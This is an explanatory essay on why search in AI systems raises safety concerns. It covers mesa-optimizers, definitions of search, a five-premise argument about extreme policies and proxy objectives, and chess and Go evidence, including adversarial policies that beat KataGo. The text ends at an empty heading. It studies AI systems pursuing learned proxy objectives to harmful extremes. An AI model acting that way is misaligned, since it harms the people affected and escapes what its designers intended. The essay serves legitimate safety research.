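# Why search is a safety concern: how it generalises beyond training data and reaches extreme policies

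## What search is and what the argument claims

Search is the process of generating or narrowing down candidates, such as actions, plans or whole strategies, and selecting one that scores well on some measure. A chess program searches when it compares lines of play and picks the move with the best rating, as does navigation software when it looks for the quickest route between two addresses. Most uses of search are harmless, but some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, single it out as a source of danger. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), a post by Rubi Hudson on the Alignment Forum, says search is concerning because of "its ability to generalize and find extreme policies" beyond those a system showed on its training data.

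Hudson makes the remark in passing, in a post about detecting search inside neural networks, and does not argue for it. Five years earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had asked what follows if training produces a network that runs a search of its own. In section 1.4 they warn that such a network could take "extremal actions outside the scope of its intended behavior" while it maximises an objective that no programmer wrote. They compare this to evolution, which favours organisms that pass on their genes. Most organisms, including plants, carry out responses that evolution has already filtered, but humans also plan. As a result, humans do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers, and some of what they do, such as deciding against having children, is very bad for passing on their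 genes. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and partly as an existence proof, and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

### A driver and a route planner

A delivery driver has memorised forty routes around the home town. When a parcel is for the hospital, the driver turns left at the church and crosses the bridge, because that is the hospital route. A rule like this, which maps a situation directly to a response without comparing alternatives, is a heuristic. A route planner is software with a street map, a travel time for every stretch of street, and a single objective, which is to minimise the minutes from door to door. (An objective is the quantity a search uses to rank options, with higher values ranked better; here it is the number of minutes with a minus sign in front.) For each parcel, the planner searches through possible routes and returns the quickest.

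The driver and the planner each follow a policy, a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. On the forty home routes the two policies could agree at every corner, in which case a supervisor who watched a year of deliveries could not tell them apart. When the firm expands to another town, the driver has no routes there and is lost, while the planner needs only the new map. The planner finds a ring road from the depot to the market that takes 14 minutes, a high street that takes 11, and a paved lane full of café tables that takes 6, and it sends the car down the lane. The lane is a pedestrian street, but the planner has not malfunctioned. Its objective covers only minutes, and the home town had no pedestrian street to expose the omission.

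In this story, the training distribution is the forty home routes and the frequency of each. More generally, it is the range of situations and behaviours that a system met in training. To call the lane an outlandish choice, we also need a reference policy, the familiar or trusted behaviour from which we measure departures, such as human demonstrations or a model trained to imitate them. In the new town, the reference policy is the way local people drive. If one local driver in a million would take a car down the lane, the planner has found an extreme policy, one that scores high on the objective and would be very improbable under the reference policy. An extreme policy need not be harmful. A legal back road that every local had forgotten would be just as extreme, and it would please the customers.

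### Competing definitions of search

The driver and the planner are at opposite ends of a range, and researchers disagree about where on it search begins. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it looks internally through a space X of possible outputs, plans or policies for elements that score high on an objective f that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no such procedure. A person did the searching earlier, by looking through possible tools for one that would do the job.

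The definition requires internal structure because a purely behavioural one would count everything as an optimiser. Even a bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective "1 for acting as this bottle cap acts, 0 otherwise". Subtler behavioural definitions have problems too. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), the post Hudson's title alludes to, discusses a popular one from Alex Flint, on which an optimizing system moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a broad range of starting points, despite disturbances. An image classifier's internal computation arguably fits this definition, since it reduces an enormous variety of pictures to a single label, layer by layer, but that does not seem to be the kind of optimisation that worries anyone.

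In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave another reason for looking inside networks. Researchers cannot estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer unless they know what one looks like internally, because training favours some kinds of network over others that behave identically. The question of definition is still open. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds difficulties with both behavioural and mechanistic accounts, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulation.

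Abram Demski replied to the 2019 definition almost immediately in *Selection vs Control* (2019), which divides optimisation into two clusters. A selection process can try any candidate and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one path through the world, and every step counts. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may well contain a simple model of where its target is going but still set its fins by formula, without comparing courses. Such a missile would have no goal in the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, a conclusion Demski finds at least questionable. A chess program does both selection and control, since it compares many moves before each turn but cannot take back the one it plays. Demski thinks the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a selection process inside it. The boundary between the two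 remains vague. The quality of feedback doesn't determine it, since gradient descent works from noisy feedback and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Demski ends the post "somewhat confused" about the whole issue.

Other researchers define search by the range of problems it can take on. A general-purpose search accepts a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well, however it works internally. Its defining feature is that it can be retargeted, as a route planner can be given a new address. NicholasKees and janus stress that such a process need not list complete candidates. Someone planning a long journey knows that nearly any workable plan includes booking a flight and getting to the airport, and so can rule out most conceivable plans without considering them individually. NicholasKees and janus measure this work in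 bits, where finding one solution among 2^N candidates takes N bits of optimisation. Singling out one route among 1,024 therefore takes ten bits, whether the process checks routes one by one or notices that every route has to cross the river.

Search can also be defined by degree. A process is more search-like the more alternatives it evaluates before returning one. By this definition, the traveller who starts from the flight hardly searches.

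Five cases show how the definitions differ: the bottle cap, the thermostat and three algorithms. A* (pronounced "A star") is a path-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the remaining distance. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves a set of linear equations by a fixed sequence of operations on its rows. Some of the entries below come from the definitions' proponents, and the rest follow from applying the definitions.

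| Case | Explicit objective | Selection or control | General-purpose search | Candidates compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Not search | Neither | Not search | None |
| Thermostat | Not search | Control | Not search | Two at most |
| A* path-finding | Search | Selection | Search | Many |
| Gradient descent | Search | Selection | Search | Many, over a full training run |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | Probably not search | Closer to control | Disputed | None |

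The thermostat is less clear-cut than it looks, since, as Hudson points out, one could describe it as searching over the options "up" and "down". People also disagree about Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves any solvable set of linear equations without trying a single wrong answer. Critics of the general-purpose definition object that it would absurdly count this method as a search. Defenders answer that a method for one kind of problem is not general, but they do not specify how broad a class of problems it would have to cover. Counting candidates clearly excludes Gauss-Jordan elimination but has a worse defect. A perfectly efficient search would never look at an inferior option, so its count would drop to one, indicating the least danger just as the process became most capable.

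Hudson tried to write a definition of search that would cover every case, starting from three methods with little in common. "Babble and prune" generates random options and uses the best of them to focus the next batch; gradient descent repeatedly modifies one option; binary search begins with the whole space and discards half of what remains at each step. Hudson lists ten kinds of substep that such methods combine, including generating, eliminating, comparing, merging and splitting options. The resulting definition is roughly a process that forms initial sets of options for actions, outcomes or points in between, keeps deriving new sets from the old ones, and stops when it has chosen a single action. Hudson believes this covers every reasonable case but calls it useless, because it is "far too broad to provide actionable guidance" to anyone trying to find search in a network.

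The safety argument can use a looser definition of search than the work of detecting search in a network can. The argument needs a process that generates or narrows down candidates and an objective that selects among them, and the process can list candidates or rule out many at once with little difference to the argument. But Hudson also observes that many algorithms that fit the broad definition suggest no overarching goal for the system that runs them. If no stable objective selects among the candidates, the system has nothing in particular to pursue to extremes, and showing that a network searches would tell us less about its safety than it appears to.

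### Where search occurs

Training is itself a search, in which a learning algorithm such as gradient descent looks through possible settings of a network's parameters for one that scores well. Each candidate is an entire policy, and the one selected may do no searching itself. Suppose the delivery firm tried out ten thousand drivers, each with a different set of memorised routes, and kept the fastest. That driver's routes might well include a pedestrian street. But a supervisor in the passenger seat would soon find out, because the driver follows the same routes after the contest as during it.

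Added search is search that engineers build around a model. They may use tree search, which explores possible continuations from a given position, or sample many answers from the model and keep the best. Because engineers write the procedure, they know it is there and can usually say what it maximises.

Learned search is search that a network develops during training, without anyone programming it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below", because it sits one level below the algorithm that trained it. Their example of what one might look like is TreeQN, a game-playing network that plans by tree search over its internal representation of the game. TreeQN's designers built the search in, so it shows only that a network can perform search. Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary training produces search that nobody designed.

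The distinction affects when new extreme policies can appear. When training finds such policies, developers can at least inspect them in the situations where training found them. A system that searches while in use can come up with new ones in situations its developers never examined. In a mesa-optimizer, the training objective also no longer applies once training ends, and the network's actions then depend, as Hubinger and colleagues note, on whatever objective it has internally.

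Current language models do a good deal of search, on a broad definition of the term. According to Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, developers since late 2024 have been scaling up both reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs, and the computation that a model spends on each answer. More reinforcement learning means more search in training. Computation per answer is harder to classify because it can be used in different ways. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, separates external methods, such as taking a vote among many answers, from methods that a model learns in training, such as writing a longer chain of thought (the working that a model produces before it answers) or running more agents side by side. External voting is added search. A model that tries one approach in its chain of thought, rejects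 it and tries another is also searching, but it does so in more or less plain language and no engineer wrote the procedure, so this falls somewhere between added and learned search.

Tillman focuses mainly on what happens when such a system gets more computation than it had in training. Let N be an amount of computation large enough that tasks using N or less account for 99% of all the computation in the training run. Tillman calls it compute extrapolation when performance keeps rising as a single task gets ten or a thousand times N. Game-playing programs have done this for years. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, used 1,600 simulations per move in training and could keep improving with far more in play. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably could not do this. Tillman reads the evidence as showing that AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only within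 the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. Where they have, users can run a longer search than almost any the developers had a chance to observe.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Hudson's remark nor the warning in section 1.4 comes with its reasoning laid out in steps. Reconstructed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems search.
2. Search stays competent on unfamiliar problems.
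3. Search returns extreme policies.
4. The objective that the search follows is reliable only near the training data.
5. Many high-scoring extreme policies are harmful.

Therefore, good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of safety for a system that searches than for one that does not.

The claim that some systems search (1) is beyond dispute for training and for added search, and is controversial only for learned search. Competence on unfamiliar problems (2) means effectiveness at the system's own objective, whether or not that objective is good. Hubinger said on AXRP that search "generalizes really well". *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the 2019 paper that was also posted separately, contrasts tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules, with human survival on the savanna, which seems to have rewarded search. But a search can do only as well as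 its model of the world allows, as *Selection vs Control* points out. If the planner's map of the new town shows a bridge that fell down last year, the planner will still route cars to it.

Search tends to find extreme policies (3), but whether it does depends on which candidates are available. In many towns the quickest route is the one everybody takes, and a planner restricted to bus routes could not have returned the café lane.

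Premise 4 depends on the idea of a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want but can differ from it. In the home town, "fewest minutes" and "fewest minutes on streets open to cars" give the same route every time, so nobody notices that the firm installed the first but wanted the second. Learned search adds another way to end up with a proxy, because its objective comes from training and nobody writes it down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red objects both earn full reward in training, so in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

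The word "many" in premise 5 allows for extreme policies that are good, such as the forgotten back road. People use search largely because it finds good options that nobody had thought of, and an argument against every extreme policy would wrongly condemn those too.

The argument works only if premises 2 to 5 all hold. A planner that could not read the new map would fail visibly. One that kept to streets where people already drive would do little damage, even with a crude objective. And if the objective included the ban on pedestrian streets, pedestrians at least would be safe however unusual the planner's routes were.

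How much weaker does the evidence become? By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, a good record supports the hypothesis that a system is safe to the extent that the following ratio exceeds 1:

P(good record | safe) / P(good record | unsafe)

The planner's record in the home town would be spotless whether its objective included the ban on pedestrian streets or counted only minutes, because the town had no pedestrian street to drive down. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, and a year of perfect deliveries gives no evidence about which objective the planner has. The driver's record is informative because the forty observed routes are all the routes the driver knows. If one of them included a pedestrian street, the driver would have used it in front of the supervisor. A spotless record would then be very unlikely, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is very large.

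That comparison understates the risk from heuristics, because the driver's are tied to particular addresses. Matthew Barnett's *malign generalization without internal search* (2020) describes a lunar lander whose training environment always has a red landing pad. The lander learns to set its thrusters one way if red ground lies to the left, another way if it lies to the right, and a third way if it is directly below. At a site with a blue pad and a red crater, it flies competently into the crater. It never compares alternatives, and its training record, like the planner's, did not reveal the fault. In the comments, Hubinger accepted that simple examples of this kind exist, but replied that a system still seems to need optimisation to get capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett had anticipated this reply by suggesting that a system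 governed by fixed rules could become highly capable by calling on powerful subroutines, some of which search, while the fault lay in the rules that decide when to call them.

Barnett's case shows that search is not necessary for a system to fail competently outside its training distribution. It is a weaker objection to the comparison in the conclusion, because the lander can go wrong only by following red ground, whereas a planner can exploit any gap in its objective that the map makes available, including gaps no one has noticed. But that comparison depends on a searching system having a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume this, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

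## Why search keeps working on unfamiliar problems

Suppose two programs can get through a maze. The first is a fixed list of turns, such as left, left, right. The second contains a map of the walls, the position of the exit, and a procedure that traces paths across the map until one reaches the exit. If somebody moves a wall near the start, the list fails there and its later turns are useless, while the second program needs only a corrected map. If the exit moves, the second program needs only the new position. A programmer could also swap in a faster tracing procedure without changing the map or the exit. The second program keeps working after these changes because its model of the world, its objective and its procedure are separate parts, whereas the list of turns combines all three.

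Every heuristic has this weakness to some extent, because a designer or a training process has to fix it in advance for every case it will meet. A search works out its answer when it meets the case, which is how the route planner could deliver parcels in a town where it had no routes. Hubinger and colleagues add that training can repair a bad heuristic only after it has failed, whereas a network that searches can adjust to a new problem at once. They also note that a search may be simpler to learn. Spelling out a path through 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, but a program that solves any maze can be a few lines long. If training favours short programs, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze.

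### A model of when search pays

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small mathematical model. They start from the idea that reliably good performance takes some minimum number of bits of optimisation. Training can supply those bits in advance, or the trained system can supply them while it runs. The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of kinds of problem in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
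- P is the optimisation, in bits, that training can apply in total. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimisation, in bits, that the trained system applies to each problem as it meets it.
- f(x) is the part of P that training has to spend to produce a system capable of x bits.

After training has paid for the search, P − f(x) bits remain for tuning heuristics. Those bits have to cover all N kinds of problem, so each kind gets (P − f(x))/N. The search does not have to share, because it can put all x bits into the problem at hand. If training picks the x that gives each problem the most optimisation, then

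x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], subject to f(x) ≤ P.

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that each bit of search takes 50 bits of training, so f(x) = 50x and x can be at most 20. The total for each problem is then (1000 − 50x)/N + x, which rearranges to 1000/N + x(1 − 50/N). Search therefore lowers the total when N is below 50 and raises it when N is above 50, in which case all 1,000 bits of training should go to search.

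| Kinds of problem (N) | Heuristics only (x = 0) | Search only (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 20 bits |
| 50 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 20 bits |

In the bottom row, heuristics can only pick out the better half of each problem's options, while search can pick out one option in about a million.

The all-or-nothing switch comes from assuming that f(x), the number of bits needed for x bits of search, grows linearly. If each extra bit of search needs more than the last, as with f(x) = 2.5x², the best policy is often a mixture. With N = 50, training should then use 250 bits for 10 bits of search and the other 750 for heuristics. Each problem gets 15 bits from heuristics and 10 from search, for a total of 25, compared with 20 from either method alone.

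Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and their footnotes identify several. N is vague because one can divide an environment into kinds at different levels of detail. They assume that f(x), the optimisation needed to produce the search, doesn't depend on how varied the environment is, because a search algorithm looks much the same everywhere, but they accept that this can't be completely true. Run-time computing power also limits x, and this limit matters more as training grows. If P rises to a million bits while hardware still holds x at 20, then even with N = 1,000 the heuristics supply 999 bits per problem and the search adds only 20.

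The most doubtful assumption seems to be that each kind of problem needs a completely distinct policy. If the 1,000 kinds fall into 40 families, and one set of heuristics works for a whole family, the tuning is split only 40 ways. Heuristics then supply 25 bits per problem and outperform search again. The value of search on unfamiliar problems therefore depends on how much they have in common with familiar ones, and we can't learn that from the model.

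### What search adds to a trained network

Engineers can measure the effect of search directly in board games, because the strongest programs combine learned heuristics with search that can be switched off. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has a policy network that gives each possible move a probability and a value network that estimates who will win. Its Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows a promising line of play, uses the value network to rate the resulting position, and updates its estimates of the moves that led there. During training, the policy network learns to imitate the moves the search settles on.

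*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Each played in three versions: the policy network alone, the value network alone, and the full program with 400 simulated lines per move. The paper gives the results as Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other.

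| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a lead of that size scores about 93 or 94 per cent. On a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, AlphaZero solved 56.1 per cent with its policy network, 82.0 per cent with its value network and 95.6 per cent with search. The value network results slightly overstate what the network can do without search, because it can choose a move only by rating the position after each legal one, which is a search one move deep.

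These positions are only mildly unfamiliar. Chess has so many positions that almost every game soon reaches some that were in no training game, but the rules never change and the positions are of the usual kind. The table is therefore good evidence that search helps on new examples of a familiar problem, but weaker evidence that it helps on a new problem.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can substitute for search in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, all with a 64-node search tree. Jones then varied the tree from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9×9 board, and larger trees made the same network substantially stronger. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth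 of the run-time compute, until the tree was down to a single node.

Jones had expected run-time compute to be much more efficient than training compute, and reasoned that search has to optimise only for the position on the board, while training has to optimise for the whole distribution of positions. The diversity model divides by N for the same reason. But the trade-off Jones found between the two is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every kind of problem needs its own policy. If each Hex position were a separate kind of problem, no feasible amount of training could replace even a small search. Training could replace search because positions have a lot in common, so what a network learns from one helps with others.

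The exchange rate between training compute and run-time search comes from one simple game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result does not show how training compute trades off against run-time search.

### Strong chess without lookahead

Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally, given realistic limits on computing. Ruoss and colleagues trained such networks using transformers, the type of network behind language models. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained the transformers to predict the resulting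 15 billion ratings. During a game, the network rates each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-rated move without looking at any replies.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with its search. Memorising positions cannot explain this, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. In the tournament the network scored 2299, well above AlphaZero's networks without search and well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version that had supplied its ratings. (The human and tournament figures come from different pools of players, so they can't be compared directly.)

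This is probably the best evidence against a sharp division between search that generalises and heuristics that don't. But the network learned from annotations that Stockfish produced by search, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on an unparallelised engine. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than the engine it learned from. To train one for a game nobody had analysed, someone would have to run the search first.

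The network also played oddly in positions it had almost won. It could rate several moves at close to a 100 per cent chance of winning, and because it had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch between different ways of winning and sometimes let the game slip to a draw. Ruoss and colleagues got round this by letting Stockfish, which uses search, choose among the top five moves when the network rated all five above 99 per cent. The "searchless" player therefore relied on a little search to finish games it was winning.

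Later work has made networks without tree search stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a transformer designed around the structure of chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions similar in size to their own networks play better and use less computation. One with 240 million parameters recognises a fortress, a defensive set-up that holds a draw, and finds the only move that reaches it. It also finds a long king march from a famous game by the grandmaster Nigel Short. Plans of that length look like the product of lookahead, and such networks may do some internally. In smaller-scale tests by Ruoss and colleagues, networks with 8 or 16 layers solved about 80 per cent of puzzles, against 55 per cent for a 2-layer network with the same number of parameters. A deeper network has more steps to work through a line of play,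 but it may also just compute better heuristics, so playing strength alone does not show whether Hubinger and colleagues were right.

### When the model or the evaluation is wrong

When a search's model is wrong, as with the route planner's fallen bridge, the search favours plans that the model overrates, so the error in the plan it chooses is larger than the model's average error. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each really worth 50 points. Its model rates 980 of them correctly, ten of them 20 points too low and ten 20 points too high. A plan picked at random would have a 1 in 100 chance of being overrated, but the planner picks an overrated plan every time because those plans have the highest ratings. The underrated plans do little harm here, since the planner can choose others that are just as good. But if one of the ten overrated plans were really worth nothing and the model rated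 it at 71, the planner would choose it over all the others.

An experiment with Go programs suggests how much the model can matter. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker used tree search, so it needed a model of how KataGo would reply. Against a version of KataGo that searched just 8 positions per move, the attacker won 88 per cent of games when it simulated KataGo exactly, including its search. With the same network, it won only 15 per cent when it modelled KataGo as playing straight from its policy network. A later and stronger attacker did about as well with the crude model as with the exact one, at least against opponents with small searches, so a wrong model does not always reduce the win rate this much.

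KataGo has an exact model of the rules of Go, but it cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it has to rely on its value network. The later attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. For most of a typical game, the network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only a move before the capture. Human amateurs could beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

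More search made KataGo less vulnerable to the attacker but didn't remove the vulnerability. The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network without search and 97.3 per cent when KataGo explored 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. With a million positions per move the attacker still won 82 per cent, and with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it won 72 per cent. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97 per cent is too large to be chance.

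A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these attacks, suggested that a search of that size misses the capture because the network rates the crucial moves so low that the tree search almost never tries them. This fits the way the search works. It uses the same network to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate the positions where they end, so if the network misjudges rings of stones, both steps go wrong.

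Training the network on the problem helped more than searching. From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the new network beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved network, the attacker won 47 per cent of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

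Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences and beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on these positions. The second was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer.

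| Defender | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row shows a different attacker. The attacker in the top row used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and this worked less well against larger searches. The other four captured rings. Another ring attack on the defender from the nine rounds won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so search was almost a full defence in that case. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

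These opponents were trained to find KataGo's weakest positions, and KataGo handles most unfamiliar positions much better. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start and with KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move. A program can be that strong in ordinary play and still lose to an opponent whom amateurs can beat. For premise 2, this implies that search guided by a learned evaluation stays competent only where the evaluation is roughly right or the search can reach far enough to correct it.

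### A difference of degree

One can object that none of this shows a difference in kind between search and heuristics. The chess transformers play well in positions that weren't in their training data, and Barnett's lunar lander flew competently at a site unlike any in its training, although it flew to the wrong place. Meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, also produces skills that carry over to new tasks, and it isn't clear that the system compares alternatives when it uses them. Learned search is also a product of training, so a network that searches on familiar inputs isn't guaranteed to do so on very strange ones.

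I think this objection is largely right about current systems, in which the two are mixed.

People also combine search with heuristics. Someone new to a logic puzzle tries a move, gets stuck and backtracks, and after enough puzzles starts to recognise solutions at sight. When the puzzles change and recognition fails, they return to trial and error. Similarly, in AlphaZero's training, search finds better moves and the network learns to produce them directly. Search helps most where heuristics fail, so its advantage should grow with distance from the training data, provided that the model and the evaluation remain accurate there.

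A difference of degree is enough for the safety argument, which requires only that good behaviour in training be weaker evidence for a system that searches. But if the difference is only one of degree, we can infer little about how far a system's competence will extend from the fact that it searches. That depends more on whether the system can check its candidates against something reliable. A program that could search every line of play in Go to the end of the game would need no learned evaluation, and would not misjudge a ring of stones. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, however, so KataGo has to stop searching early and rely on its network's evaluation.

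## Why search returns extreme policies

Premise 3 is that the more candidates a search compares, the less probable its choice tends to be under the reference policy, provided that the highest-scoring candidates are rare under that policy and the search can reach them. A search can do well on an unfamiliar problem without choosing an unusual answer.

The word "extreme" can mean three things here:

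- A policy can be improbable, meaning that the reference policy would very rarely produce it. This is the sense in the definition of an extreme policy.
- It can push something to a limit because the objective takes no account of it. A planner that also controlled the car's speed would pass the café tables as fast as the engine allowed.
- It can be new in kind, unlike anything that anyone demonstrated. A planner with access to the city's traffic lights might hold every cross street at red.

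A policy can be improbable, push a variable to its limit, or be new in kind. These often go together, but they don't have to. Taking the forgotten back road is improbable, but the road is an ordinary street. If all the local drivers take the high street at exactly the speed limit, they push their speed to its limit without doing anything improbable. The mathematics of selection deals mainly with improbability. Whether a search also pushes variables to their limits depends on what the objective omits, and whether it finds something new in kind depends on which policies it can reach.

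### Measuring the distance from familiar behaviour

Raw probability is a poor measure of how unusual a behaviour is, because almost everything is improbable in detail. Any particular 300-word answer from a language model had a minute chance of appearing word for word. A better measure looks at how much more often a new policy P does something than the reference policy Q did. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

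D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over every behaviour x.

To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of the factor by which P makes each behaviour more likely, then average these logarithms using P's own frequencies. If one local driver in a million would use the café lane and the planner always does, the divergence is log 1,000,000, which is 13.8 nats using natural logarithms or 20 bits using base-2 logarithms. A planner that always took the forgotten back road would be just as far from the locals if that road were equally rare, so the measure does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Because it is an average, the divergence can also be small for a policy that occasionally does something very strange. A planner that used the café lane on one trip in a hundred, ten thousand times as often as the locals, would be only 0.08 nats from them.

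The simplest kind of added search is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. To find how far this moves behaviour, replace each score by its rank u, the share of the model's possible answers that score lower. If scores are continuous, so that no two answers tie, the rank of a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single answer. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, which leaves

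log n − (n − 1)/n.

The score no longer appears in the formula, so ranking answers by a meaningless checksum of their text would move behaviour just as far as ranking them with a perfect judge of quality.

| Samples (n) | Distance from the reference policy | Expected best of n standard normal draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 4.86 |

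The last column shows how many standard deviations above the average the best score is likely to be, if scores follow a normal curve. The value for ten samples comes from a University of Washington table, and the other two follow from the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For the largest of n samples, that integral is n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx, where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The distance more than doubles between a thousand samples and a million, but the best score rises by only 1.6 standard deviations.

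*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula for the distance, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound when answers can repeat. If a model says yes or no with equal probability and the scorer rates yes higher, the best of a million samples is almost certainly yes, but the distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the samples are unlikely to contain the same one twice.

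*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a model in which the value of a response follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. It proves that no policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average value by more than σ√(2K). A gain of g standard deviations therefore needs at least g²/2 nats, which is 2 nats for a gain of two standard deviations and 12.5 for a gain of five. At 5.9 nats the largest possible gain is 3.44 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000 already achieves 3.24. So when scores follow a normal curve, a policy can reach a very high average score only by moving far from familiar behaviour, whether or not search produced it. Search matters because it is an effective way to reach such scores.

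Best-of-n sampling is a mild form of search. It cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as before, and it can return only what the model wrote. Selecting at every step goes much further. If a system picks the best of ten continuations at each of 100 steps, each choice adds at most 1.4 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, for a total of up to 140 nats. Best-of-n sampling over complete paths would need about 10^61 samples to get that far.

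A planner that builds its candidates from a map can also return routes that the reference policy would never produce. The divergence is then infinite and we learn little more from it, so we have to consider what the planner can bring about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two humanoid robots. An untrained network controls the first, which falls over and lies there. The second is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary objective, and the outcomes it prefers "may look nothing like the world as we know it". The first robot also behaves arbitrarily, but it lacks the skill to reach any remarkable outcome, good or bad.

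### What selection does to true value

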